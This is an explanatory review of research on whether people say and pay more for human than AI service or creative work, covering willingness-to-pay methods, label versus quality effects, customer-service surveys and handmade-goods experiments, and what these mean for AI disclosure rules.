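# Stated and revealed demand for human service, and what it means for AI disclosure

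## Stated preference, revealed preference and disclosure: the basic ideas

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 US residents read half of a short story, and 36.6% of them said they would pay more for human writing than for AI writing. But readers offered about the same amount for the ending whether they thought the author was a human or an AI. This was also true of the readers who said they valued human writing more.

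Research on the demand for human service studies the gap between what people say they want and what they choose. AI systems now answer customers, write stories, make pictures and console people in distress, and people often cannot tell the result from a human's work. Many say they want a human anyway, but that doesn't show how many would give up money, time or convenience to get one, or how they would react on learning that they are dealing with a machine. Lawmakers need to know both when they write rules on disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI or that an AI made the work they are seeing. Developers need to know for value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from their words, ratings or choices.

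### Saying, choosing and paying

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would pay when nothing depends on the answer. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice with consequences for the chooser. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 as a way to study demand through what people buy, since nobody could measure their satisfaction directly. The distinction depends on whether the choice has consequences, not on whether the person speaks or acts. A diner who orders fish reveals a preference just by speaking, because they will have to pay for the meal, while a shopper who fills a mock online basket for a market researcher only states one, because they don't buy anything.

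Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person would still take a good or service, and it usually differs from the actual price. *Using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak Mechanism to Teach Willingness to Pay and Consumer Surplus* (Schubert, 2023) gives the classroom example of Emily, who would pay up to $1.50 for a glass of lemonade that costs $1.10, so she buys it and comes out 40 cents ahead. An onlooker who saw only the sale would learn that the lemonade was worth at least $1.10 to her. Sales records generally have this weakness. Berry et al. (2012) point out that a decision about buying at one fixed price gives only a limit on a person's willingness to pay, which is a floor if the person buys and a ceiling if they don't.

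Experimenters who want the exact value have to ask for it, but what people say they would pay may differ from what they pay when the payment is real. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias. The usual remedy is an incentivised choice, in which the experimenter carries out whatever the participant chooses. A careless or insincere answer then has a real consequence for the participant, such as lost money or extra minutes of dull work.

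### The human premium

The human premium is the extra amount that people will pay because a human made or provides something, when quality, price and speed are the same. As a formula, for one and the same item:

human premium = willingness to pay under a "human" label − willingness to pay under an "AI" label

A reader who would pay up to $5.00 for a story as a human's work and up to $4.40 for the same story as an AI's work has a human premium of 60 cents. The premium can be zero, and it is negative for someone who prefers machine-made things. The item must be the same in every respect except whether a human or a machine provides it. A caller who gives up on a chatbot that misunderstands every question, and pays for a line with human staff, may only be buying better answers. A caller who takes the chatbot because the queue for a person is forty minutes long prefers a machine now to a human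 much later, and could still have a large human premium.

Participants who saw the same story under both labels would guess what the experiment was testing, so experimenters usually assign each participant at random to see one label and then compare the two groups' averages. This comparison doesn't show how preferences vary among readers. The average premium would be zero if nobody cared who wrote the story, but also if half the readers would pay 50 cents more for a human author and the other half would pay 50 cents more for a machine.

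The literature uses the term "human premium" loosely. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) applies it to ratings: people judge a work more favourably when they believe that a person made it. Raters pay nothing, so a premium in ratings may or may not turn into a premium in money. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) comes closer to the formula. It defines a "human-provenance premium" as the extra that buyers pay for verified human labour over otherwise comparable AI output. The paper distinguishes this from a Veblen effect, in which a higher price itself raises demand because it signals status or scarcity. Buyers can pay extra for human work without seeking status.

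### Label effect and quality effect

Humans and AI systems usually produce different work, so a simple comparison between them mixes two effects. The label effect is the change in ratings or behaviour caused by describing identical content or service as "human" or "AI". The quality effect is the difference caused by what the human or machine produces, regardless of the label.

Whether a study measures the quality effect, the label effect or both depends on its design. In persuasion research, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, some experimenters show people human and AI messages without naming the source, which isolates the quality effect. Some label the same message as either human or AI, which isolates the label effect. Others name the true source of each message, so their results are the sum of both effects and can't show how large each one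 is.

Measuring only the combined effect of a message and its label can mislead badly. In *AI can help people feel heard*, messages from an AI made recipients feel more heard than messages from humans did, but believing that a message came from an AI made them feel less heard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that with accurate labels, the two effects offset each other and recipients felt equally heard by either source. An experiment with only accurate labels would have found that the source makes no difference.

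The way out is to vary the maker and the label separately within one experiment. Here is such a design with invented numbers, in which four groups of readers give their willingness to pay for a short story:

| Average willingness to pay (invented) | No label | Label naming the true author |
|---|---|---|
| Story by a human | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| Story by an AI | $5.00 | $4.30 |

Without labels, the AI's stories lead by $1.00, and since readers do not know who wrote what, that lead reflects quality. With labels, the human stories lead by 20 cents. The labels therefore shift the gap by $1.20, with the human label adding 50 cents and the AI label taking away 70. That $1.20 is the human premium, provided that each label changes the price by the same amount on either kind of story. A researcher who had only the right-hand column would estimate the value of a human author at 20 cents, a sixth of the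 true figure.

The proviso matters because truthful labels never put the word "AI" on a human's story, so testing it requires some false labels. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, combined real and AI-generated portraits with three labelling conditions (no label, "Made with AI", "Made by a human") in a laboratory study, so some portraits carried the wrong origin. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, used only truthful labels. They sold participants small computer games, some designed by an AI alone and some by a person working with an AI, and told only some of the buyers which was which. Their "human" games, like much human work today, involved a good deal of AI, so the study compares some human involvement with none.

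People also guess who made a work when it has no label. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which thousands of people judged whether pictures were by humans or by AI, and found that respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they had picked it as their favourite. If buyers can already tell human work from AI work without labels, a label adds no information, and a labelling experiment will find no label effect, however much they care about the difference.

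A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that willingness to pay rises in proportion to a buyer's confidence that a human made the item. Let *h* be the average confidence, without labels, for items that a human did make, and *a* the average confidence for items that an AI made. The shift that the two-by-two design measures is then

measured shift = human premium × (1 − (*h* − *a*))

If buyers guess perfectly, *h* is 1, *a* is 0 and the measured shift is zero. If they cannot tell at all, *h* equals *a* and the design recovers the whole premium. Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether buyers could tell. Their uninformed buyers put the chance of human design at 58.2% for human-designed games and 59.3% for AI-designed ones, so guessing cannot have masked a preference in their data. The two labels need not be equally strong, because buyers who already lean towards assuming a human,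 as these did, learn more from the word "AI" than from the word "human". This is why the AI label moves the price further in the invented table.

### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

All of this takes for granted that someone can find out a person's willingness to pay. Asking "what is the most you would pay?" invites a low answer from anyone who hopes for a bargain and a high one from anyone who wants to look generous. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a way round the problem in 1964, and experimenters still rely on it. It has three steps:

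1. The participant states the highest price they would pay.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random, in a way that the participant's statement cannot influence.
3. If the drawn price is at or below the stated price, the participant buys the item and pays the drawn price. If it is above, the participant pays nothing and goes without.

Conlon and Schwardmann drew their prices with a spinner that stopped somewhere between $0.00 and $1.00. Take a player to whom a game is worth exactly 60 cents. The table gives the player's gain or loss, in cents, for an understatement, the truth and an overstatement:

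| Drawn price | States 40 | States 60 (true value) | States 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| 50 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stating 80 instead of 60 changes the outcome only when the price falls between 60 and 80, and then the player pays more than the game is worth. Stating 40 changes the outcome only when the price falls between 40 and 60, and then the player misses a bargain. Neither misstatement ever helps, because the stated figure affects whether the player buys but not the price. Economists call truth-telling a weakly dominant strategy here because it never does worse than any other answer and sometimes does better.

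Small errors cost little, though. If every price from 0 to 100 cents is equally likely, an answer that is off by *d* cents costs *d*²/200 cents on average, or 2 cents for an error of 20 and an eighth of a cent for an error of 5. The procedure removes the motive to misstate one's value, but it gives people little financial reason to work that value out carefully.

Participants also have to understand the mechanism, and not all of them do. Researchers can check by selling something with a known value. Schubert offered 238 students a $10 bill, for which the right answer is $10; 64% gave that answer in a practice round and 93% when the round counted. Burchardi, de Quidt and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field*, sold villagers in rural Uganda a voucher that they could exchange at once for 1,400 shillings, and about 86% stated the best price. They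 used scratchcards printed beforehand so that participants could see that their answers didn't affect the price. In earlier laboratory work that they cite, many participants stated less than $2 for a token worth $2. A human premium is the difference between the two label groups, so it stays the same if people in both groups state 10 cents too little. Random confusion does more harm because it adds noise that can hide a small premium.

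However, step 3 has to happen. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of how people value AI-generated text, explained the procedure to participants and gave them a $15 allowance to bid with, but did not carry out the purchases. As the paper acknowledges, the bids are closer to survey answers than to incentivised choices.

### Three demands that people run together

"People want humans" can mean at least three things. A bank customer may want a person to handle the request. They may be content with a chatbot as long as they can reach a human when something goes wrong. Or they may not mind who answers but want to know whether it is a person or a chatbot. Evidence that customers want one of these things does not show that they want another.

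Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) studied the demand for a human provider in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Participants imagined a painful situation, chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and then read a consoling reply that actually came from the source they chose. They chose humans more often, but rated the AI's replies higher when they chose AI. So people don't want a human only because they expect a better reply. The study doesn't measure the demand for knowing the source, because every participant knew it from the start.

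The option of reaching a human has value even to a customer who never uses it, much as insurance does. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which humans took over customer service chats that an AI had begun. When a question was beyond the AI's abilities, the takeover kept service quality on a par with fully human chats. Takeovers worked much less well when a monitoring algorithm triggered them because the customer was already frustrated. These results show how well a takeover repairs a conversation, but they don't measure demand for the option. Measuring that would require offering customers an AI-only service and an AI service with human backup at different prices, and seeing which they chose.

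People can want to know whether a human or an AI is serving them without preferring a human. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants ranked possible sources of written comments. Purely human comments came first, AI comments fourth, and comments with no disclosure last. These participants would rather have a comment they know came from an AI than one of unknown origin. The ranking is a stated preference, and participants gave up nothing to express it, so it doesn't show how much they would give up to learn a comment's source.

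People who want a human provider have a reason to want disclosure, since they can't act on that preference without knowing whether the provider is human. There are also other reasons to want it. A patient may decide how much to confide, or a customer how to phrase a complaint, based on whether a person will read it. People may therefore want to know even if the human premium is zero. Experiments that assign labels at random measure what people do with the information once they have it. They don't settle whether people want it, because participants can't choose whether to find out.

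## What people say in surveys about human and AI service

In February and March 2026, Gartner (2026), a firm that sells research and advice to executives, surveyed 3,566 customers, some of whom were buying for a business. Half said that their interactions were easier when companies used generative AI, and 87% said it was essential that these companies also offer a way to reach a human agent. The two shares add up to 137%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of customers held both views.

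In the same survey, 49% of customers said they would have accepted a chatbot had the company offered one, but only 7% used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact. Gartner attributes the difference to bad experiences, and reports that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a negative one. Availability may also explain some or all of the difference, because the 49% assumes that a chatbot is offered, while the 7% is a share of all latest contacts. Gartner's announcement doesn't give the share of contacts in which the customer could have used a chatbot. If it was 14%, half of the customers who had the chance took it, which is consistent with the 49%. If it was 100%, willingness exceeded use by 42 percentage points.

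These customers said they would accept a machine, so any gap between what they say and what they do would be the reverse of the usual one, in which people ask for humans and then settle for machines. Gartner found that customers were about three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside tool, such as ChatGPT, as to the company's own chatbot, so low use of company chatbots does not mean that customers avoid AI.

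### Preferring a human, with and without conditions

In surveys that ask whether people would rather deal with a human or an AI, most choose the human, but the size of the majority varies. Verint, which sells software that automates customer service, surveyed 5,000 US consumers in early 2026, and 61% preferred human agents (Ballard, *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1*). SurveyMonkey's *Customer service trends & statistics for 2026* reports 79%, from an online panel of 2,017 US adults in December 2025. AnswerConnect (2026), which sells a telephone answering service with human staff, commissioned a poll of 6,000 people in the US, the UK and Canada in April 2026, in which 85% preferred a real person and 5% preferred AI. In a poll by the web-hosting company Kinsta, 93.4% preferred a human, according to SalesTechStar's *AI Has Taken Over Customer Service, but Consumers Want Humans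 Back*.

SurveyMonkey, which sells survey software, says 79% of people "strongly" prefer a human, but it also reports the shares as 70% of women and 60% of men. No mix of those two groups can average 79%, so the larger figure may include people with a mild preference.

ServiceForge's *Keep Service Human* (2025), a report on an October 2025 poll of 6,000 people in the same three countries as AnswerConnect's, includes a typical question: "would you rather speak to a real person, or AI?" The question doesn't specify how good or fast the service would be, so one respondent may picture an expert who picks up at once, while another may picture forty minutes on hold. Their answers therefore mix the human premium with guesses about quality and speed. Asked for their reasons, people in SurveyMonkey's research mostly mentioned quality: 61% thought human agents understood their needs better, and 53%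 thought they explained things more thoroughly.

Other surveys specify some of the conditions, such as the outcome or the waiting time. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, surveyed 15,000 consumers in seven markets with SurveyMonkey. CX Dive reports that four in five said they would prefer human support even if the outcome and waiting time were the same. Metrigy, a research firm that advises companies and technology vendors, surveyed 503 North American consumers in April 2025. Its chief executive, Robin Gareiss, reports that 84.7% preferred a human to an AI agent, and that 80.1% still did when assured of a solution. The assurance covered both human and AI, according to Smart Customer Service's *85% of Consumers Prefer Interacting with Humans vs. AI Agents*. If respondents believed the assurance, doubts about whether the AI would succeed explain less than five percentage points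 of the preference for humans.

Companies that sell automation tend to ask about automation that works very well. Verint asked people who preferred human agents whether they would switch to automated self-service that could fully resolve their issue, and 69% said yes. Those who still preferred a human made up about 19% of the whole sample, far below Metrigy's 80%. But Verint asked them to imagine better automation but not better human service, so they may have been comparing it with a long wait for an agent. Some who said they would switch may also have meant only that they would tolerate the automated service.

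Parloa and Decagon sell AI agents for customer service. Parloa commissioned a poll of 1,001 US adults, described in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026). More than half admitted trying to get round chatbots, but 85% said they were likely to embrace a system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Decagon surveyed 2,077 US adults, and Russell's *Survey* reports the results for those under 45. Twilio, which sells communications software and AI tools to businesses, surveyed 7,652 consumers in 18 markets, and *Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the Australian results.

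| Source | What the question specified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerConnect | Nothing beyond human or AI | 85% prefer a human |
| CX Dive, on HubSpot and SurveyMonkey | Same outcome and waiting time | About 80% prefer a human |
| Gareiss, on Metrigy | Human and AI both resolve the issue | 80.1% prefer a human |
| Lagonsin, on Twilio in Australia | AI resolves the issue faster | About 33% prefer AI |
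| Ballard, on Verint | Automation fully resolves the issue | 69% of those who prefer humans would switch |
| Russell, on Decagon, ages 18 to 44 | AI meets criteria such as being faster, more accurate and more available | 86% prefer AI |

The same people could truthfully give all of these answers. Someone who would pay a $2 premium for a human will choose the human when the two services are otherwise equal, but the AI when it saves them time worth $5. Neither type of question measures the size of the premium, because the first tests only whether it is above zero and the second tests only whether it is smaller than the value of the AI's advantage.

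Twilio's survey found that Australians spend an average of 101 seconds trying to reach a person, while dealing with the AI saves them 63 seconds, according to Lagonsin. The time they spend could reflect how much they value human contact, but many callers may just want an answer, whether from a person or an AI, since only 25% of Australians said that AI agents fully resolve their query most or all of the time.

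### Wanting a way to reach a human

Gartner's 87% measures demand for access to a human. In Kinsta's poll, 88.8% of respondents thought companies should always offer the option of a human. SurveyMonkey lists Kinsta's figure, rounded to 89%, among its own statistics.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who don't sell customer-service products, surveyed 2,122 US adults. More than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). WDBO's *Hate AI support?* (2026) reports that the demand was consistent across party lines and among people who view AI positively. Both headlines refer to customer support, but people can lose their liberty or income through a mistake in the settings surveyed, so the result may not apply to routine customer service, such as a question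 about a late parcel.

Being able to reach a human can satisfy part of the demand for human service. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to engage with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a human. Among the things Verint's respondents valued, solving a problem without a human ranked second and easy access to a human ranked third.

None of these questions attached a cost to the option, and few people would turn down a free one. When Kinsta did ask about paying, 42% said they would pay extra for access to human representatives. Some of them might pay only ten cents, and others ten dollars.

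### Wanting to know which it is

The best survey evidence comes from Pew Research Center (2025), a US polling organisation that has no stake in the market and publishes its exact questions. It recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, whereas many commercial polls use people who signed up to take surveys. In June 2025 it surveyed 5,023 US adults. Of these, 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). A year later Pew asked 3,488 adults about medicine, and 72% said it was extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them about any use of AI in their care (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Similarly,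 in a commercial survey by Twilio, 89% of Australians wanted companies to tell them explicitly when they were dealing with AI.

Support for labelling looks weaker when people choose among several measures. The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey questioned 25,904 people across all 27 EU countries in June 2026, AgenSIR (2026) reports. Asked for their priorities in tackling false or misleading information, 38% chose clear labelling of AI-generated or manipulated content, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. More chose tougher sanctions for illegal content (44%) and stronger rules for platforms (40%). These results aren't directly comparable with Pew's American ones, because Pew's respondents could call labelling important without ranking it against anything else, and they were thinking about AI content in general, not only about misinformation.

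Pew also asked how people would feel on learning that AI was involved in something. In the customer service question, respondents imagined an online chat with a representative who was helpful, and who later turned out to be an AI chatbot. Because the help was good in either case, the answers describe a label effect, though only an imagined one. Each question went to about half of the sample:

| AI's role in the imagined case | Would feel worse (%) | No change (%) | Would feel better (%) |
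|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a candidate's speech | 71 | 25 | 3 |
| Decides on a loan | 57 | 35 | 8 |
| Wrote an informative news article | 56 | 36 | 7 |
| Made a painting they liked | 49 | 48 | 3 |
| Recommended a doctor's promising treatment | 45 | 41 | 13 |
| Gave helpful customer service | 41 | 53 | 6 |
| Created a song they liked | 38 | 58 | 3 |

Most Americans want to be able to tell AI content from human content, but most also say they would feel the same after learning that a helpful chatbot was not human.

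The effect of age depends on the setting. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports that 66% of adults under 30 would like a painting less if AI had made it, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. In Verint's survey, young people were the most favourable to AI, with 59% preferring it for customer service. Young adults may care more about human authorship in art than about human staff on a helpline.

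The gap is also large for news. For Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. On average, 62% were comfortable with entirely human-made news, 43% with news made by a human with some help from AI, and 12% with entirely AI-made news. A survey that offers only "human" and "AI" as options would miss the middle category. Only 19% said they saw AI labels on news daily, although 77% used news daily, so many people who give opinions about labels have little experience of them.

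### Asking for a price

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) went further than most surveys by asking for dollar amounts. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area. Respondents said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, and what they would pay for an automated version, either once or as a monthly subscription.

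The median answer was $10 for a single use and $5 a month. Respondents didn't have to pay the amounts they gave. About 29% of the single-use answers were zero, and the largest was $200,000. That one answer raises the average of the 2,429 usable answers by about $82, eight times the median, which is why the researchers reported medians.

The tasks people most wanted to automate weren't the ones they would pay the most for. Travel had the highest average score for automation, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, but the median one-off price was $5 for both. Workplace tasks had the highest median price, $15, but a below-average automation score. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to name a price above zero, but among those who did, trust didn't predict the amount.

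These prices combine the value of getting the task done, the time saved and any feelings about AI. Nobody named a price for a human doing the same work, so the prices are not human premiums. The analysis also left out negative amounts, so a zero could come from someone who saw no value in the service or from someone who would pay to keep AI out of it. The sample leaned towards enthusiasts, with 62% holding a positive view of AI. Even so, respondents trusted human workers more than AI agents (3.41 against 3.02 on a five-point scale) and trusted teams of humans and AI about as much as humans alone (3.43).

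### What survey answers can settle

Surveys are good at showing where people mind AI most. SurveyMonkey's respondents preferred human help by 85% to 5% for billing disputes, but by 67% to 13% for giving negative feedback. Of the Australians in Twilio's survey, 71% trusted AI to process a return and 42% trusted it with a medical inquiry. People may exaggerate their dislike of AI, but if they do so about equally in every answer, surveys will still rank the contexts correctly.

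Surveys can also measure support for a rule. Someone who says patients should have a legal right to see a human is expressing a political opinion, which counts even if they would never use the right. But people may support a right less once they learn that it means higher prices or longer queues, and a question that leaves out those drawbacks can't show how much their support would fall.

Surveys are worse at measuring how much people would give up for human service, because people may misjudge their own behaviour. Hypothetical bias adds to the error when the question is about money. Many people also don't claim to know what they would do. In ServiceForge's poll, 29% said they would hang up if they called a business and reached an AI, 33% said they would continue, and another 33% were not sure or said it depended.

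## Experiments that measure ratings and purchase intentions

Survey respondents have to predict how they would react to a machine, whereas researchers running a label experiment measure the reaction itself. They show participants an item, such as a mug or an advertisement, under one label or another. Participants then rate how much they like it, what it is worth or how likely they would be to buy it, without having to say whether they prefer humans.

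Participants in these experiments usually don't buy anything, so their answers are still stated preferences. A label can also change what people believe about quality. Someone who offers more for a "handmade" mug may expect better glazing. The mugs are identical, but the participant doesn't know that, so the label can have a large effect even on someone who would pay nothing extra for human work itself.

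### The handmade effect

Marketing researchers studied these questions with crafts before they studied them with AI. In *The Handmade Effect*, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015) ran four studies and found that people were more attracted to products described as handmade than to those described as machine-made. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in their review of this research, *Hand as Offense, Craftsmanship Uniqueness*, that Fuchs and his co-authors counted a product as handmade if the seller described it that way, regardless of how it was made. By this definition, the handmade effect is an effect of the label.

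The American Marketing Association's summary, *Consumers value handmade products*, describes a study in which participants imagined shopping for a gift for someone close to them. They read a list of goods described as machine-made, including ceramic mugs, soap, leather goods and stationery, and then saw pictures of handmade equivalents. Many said they would pay up to 17% more for the handmade items. This is a stated premium for an imagined purchase, and 17% is the maximum, so the average was presumably smaller. Some of the pictures also included hearts or the words "made with love", which may themselves have raised the price participants were willing to pay.

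Fuchs and his co-authors concluded that people see handmade goods as containing love. In handWERK's interview *Made with Love*, Schreier says buyers assume that craftsmen love their craft, since otherwise they would not have taken it up, and that this love passes through the hand into the product. The researchers checked five other explanations (effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and the maker's pride), and love still accounted for an important part of the effect.

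Such checks rely on what participants say about a product after seeing its label, so someone who likes a mug for another reason may still agree that it is full of love. The results on gifts are better evidence. Participants were keener to buy handmade than machine-made goods for loved ones, but not for people they were less close to. They would also pay more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best-performing product. A general belief that handmade goods are of higher quality would not produce this pattern.

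*The Mind in the Object*, by Kreuzbauer, King and Basu, offers an explanation other than love. It argues that people value handmade things because the maker has put an expression into physical form, and that this applies to symbolic objects such as art, fine pottery and jewellery. If so, being handmade should add little to the value of a bar of soap.

A good story of any kind may also explain much of the extra amount people say they would pay for human-made goods. In *Disambiguating authenticity*, 96 participants judged identical chocolate under four descriptions, each appealing to a different kind of authenticity. They said they would pay 76% more than the norm for chocolate when the description stressed craft, and between 88% and 94% more under the other three. These figures don't measure a premium for human work, because the comparison was with chocolate in general, not with chocolate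 labelled as machine-made.

### When handmade puts people off

Song, He and Jiang (2023), in *The negative handmade effect*, found that the preference reverses when people feel that they lack control over their lives. In their first study, 209 US participants wrote about either a typical day or an incident in which they had no control, and then rated a coffee mug. Later studies used a scarf (220 participants) and another mug (401 participants). The ratings combine liking with likelihood of buying, on a nine-point scale:

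| Item and situation | Handmade | Regular |
|---|---|---|
| Mug, after recalling a typical day | 6.15 | 5.21 |
| Mug, after recalling a loss of control | 4.31 | 5.23 |
| Scarf, sense of control not threatened | 7.08 | 5.83 |
| Scarf, sense of control threatened | 5.03 | 6.07 |
| Mug, advertisement about losing control | 4.94 | 6.16 |
| Mug, same advertisement, buyer can customise | 7.20 | 7.28 |

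The loss of control barely changed the regular mug's rating but lowered the handmade mug's by nearly two points. The preference also reversed in another of the studies, where participants placed real bids for a woollen coaster.

The proposed explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own. People who lack control look for it in their possessions, and an object that still seems to belong partly to its maker gives them less of it. In the scarf study, the handmade description raised the love that people saw in the scarf from 3.47 to 5.92 and lowered their sense of ownership from 6.34 to 5.17. Both effects appeared whether or not people felt in control, but ownership affected ratings only among those who felt they lacked control. Customisation can also give buyers a sense of ownership, and when it was available, the disadvantage of handmade products disappeared.

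This mechanism depends on the customer owning the product. A traveller whose flight has been cancelled may feel just as powerless but doesn't own the support agent, so the reversal gives no reason to expect that the traveller would rather deal with a machine.

The effect of a handmade label can also depend on the buyer's personality. Tuba Degirmenci, Frank Mathmann and Gary Mortimer of Queensland University of Technology asked participants to imagine buying a mug for a loved one, as QUT's *Made with Love* reported in 2025. One group read that the mug was handmade, another that it was machine-made, and a third read nothing about how it was made. The handmade label raised willingness to pay only among people who take their time over decisions. People who like to get things done quickly saw more love in the mug when it had no label. An average across both types would depend on how many of each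 the researchers recruited.

According to *Handmade brands and product variety perception*, people expect handmade brands to offer a small range, and shoppers who want to explore a wide variety are less likely to choose one. Qin and colleagues add that buyers may associate handwork with uneven quality and small, dirty workshops.

### Symbolic and practical purchases

Much of what machines now do for customers is practical, so findings about gifts may not apply to it. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, compared purchases that express something about the buyer with purely practical ones. The paper appeared online in 2020, before text and image generators were widely used.

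In one study, 144 students imagined either getting a tattoo or having one removed. The researchers told them that a human or a supervised robot could do the job with identical results. On a scale from 1 (robot) to 6 (human), the average rating was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one. Both averages are above the midpoint of 3.5, so the students leaned towards a human even for the practical job of removing a tattoo.

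In a study of spectacles, another 201 participants imagined that they had found the perfect frame or the perfect lenses, at the same price whether robots or humans made them. They favoured human production for the frame (4.47 on the same kind of scale), but for the lenses, the practical part, their average of 3.69 did not differ significantly from indifference. Like surveys that ask people to assume equal service, the study doesn't measure how much more people would pay for the human option.

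Granulo and colleagues attribute the difference to a desire for uniqueness, since people expect robots to make identical copies. Participants wanted their frames to be more unusual than their lenses, and this explained part of the gap in preference, while love, quality and the importance of the component did not. But they didn't measure the desire for precision. Buyers may want more precision in a lens than in a frame, and may expect a robot to provide it. Uniqueness may have become a weaker reason to choose a human, because an image generator can produce a different picture for every customer.

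Two further studies used drawings of a skull. Participants imagined being a doctor who wanted a poster for the office, either as decoration or to explain anatomy to patients. They saw two drawings side by side and marked on a seven-point scale which they would be more likely to buy. The researchers varied which drawing they credited to a human:

| Competing makers | Participants | Shift towards the human's drawing, as decoration | Shift, for teaching |
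|---|---|---|---|
| Human designer or algorithm, both posters printed | 322 | 2.08 | 1.05 |
| Human painter or drawing robot | 402 | 2.32 | 1.01 |

The posters were printed rather than made by hand, so the preference for a human extends to design. Design is closer to what generative AI does than knitting a scarf is.

The printed-poster design can't establish the paper's further claim that people dislike machine production for symbolic goods. The paper bases this claim on the right-hand drawing, which scored lower as decoration than as a teaching aid only when it was credited to an algorithm. But everyone chose between one human drawing and one algorithmic drawing, so a low score for one was a high score for the other. A stronger preference for the human designer, together with a left-hand skull that happened to look better on a wall, would produce the same numbers.

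### Favouring humans or disliking AI

An experiment can separate a bonus for humans from a penalty for machines only if one group sees no label. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) included such a group. Ten professional content creators from a leading consulting firm wrote advertisements for products such as an air fryer and messages for campaigns such as recycling. ChatGPT-4, a leading model at the time, did the same tasks. In two joint conditions, either the human or the AI received the other's text and determined the final version.

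Each of 1,203 online participants read texts from only one of these four sources. Some knew nothing about the sources, some knew that humans and AI might be involved, and some knew the source of each text. They rated their satisfaction and, without actually paying, said how much they would pay for the right to use the text if they were the seller and had a budget of $1,000.

Without labels, the AI's texts had higher average satisfaction than the human experts' (5.29 against 4.93 out of 7) and higher average prices (about $125 against $100, converted from the logarithms that the paper reports). Naming the human experts raised the price of their texts by about 20%, while naming ChatGPT-4 lowered the price of its texts by about 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. By these figures, the labelled texts were worth almost the same, about $120 for the humans' and $124 for the AI's, because the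 label effect nearly cancelled the AI's advantage in quality.

The evidence that people rate work higher when told a human made it is stronger than the evidence that AI involvement removes this benefit. When the AI produced the final version after seeing a human's text, naming the source raised satisfaction by 0.08 points, compared with 0.09 for purely human work. Only the 0.09 increase was statistically significant, but the two increases are too close to show that readers treat the two kinds of work differently.

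The label also conveyed prestige, since participants had read that the experts came from one of the world's best consulting firms. Zhang and Gosline argue that prestige doesn't explain the bonus, because participants who knew that experts and ChatGPT-4 were involved, but not who wrote which text, gave no higher ratings than those who knew nothing. However, those participants could not attribute any particular text to a consultant. The 20% may therefore include some respect for elite professionals that an anonymous call-centre worker would not receive.

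Music may be different from advertising copy. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports research in which listeners enjoyed AI-generated music, and even preferred it, but changed their preferences when they learned its origin. Many people listen to songs to feel something like closeness to the artist, which few seek from advertisements.

### Labels seen alone and side by side

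The size of the label effect also depends on whether people see human and AI work together. Researchers at Columbia University ran six experiments on paintings with a total of 2,965 participants. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images, half randomly labelled as human-made and half as AI-made. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The largest drops were in how expensive (0.45) and how skilful (0.30) the images seemed. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without labels.

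In the second experiment, 415 people saw the same images, but nobody saw both labels. People who saw only AI labels still judged the images less expensive and less skilful than people who saw no labels did, but ratings of qualities such as colour and complexity no longer differed.

Neef et al. tested with 952 participants whether seeing human and AI art together changes how people evaluate them. Evaluations of the two differed only when participants saw both kinds, which raised their evaluations of human art but did not lower those of AI art. Similarly, participants in the Columbia experiments found a painting labelled as human-made more creative if they had just seen one labelled as AI-made than if they had just seen another labelled as human-made.

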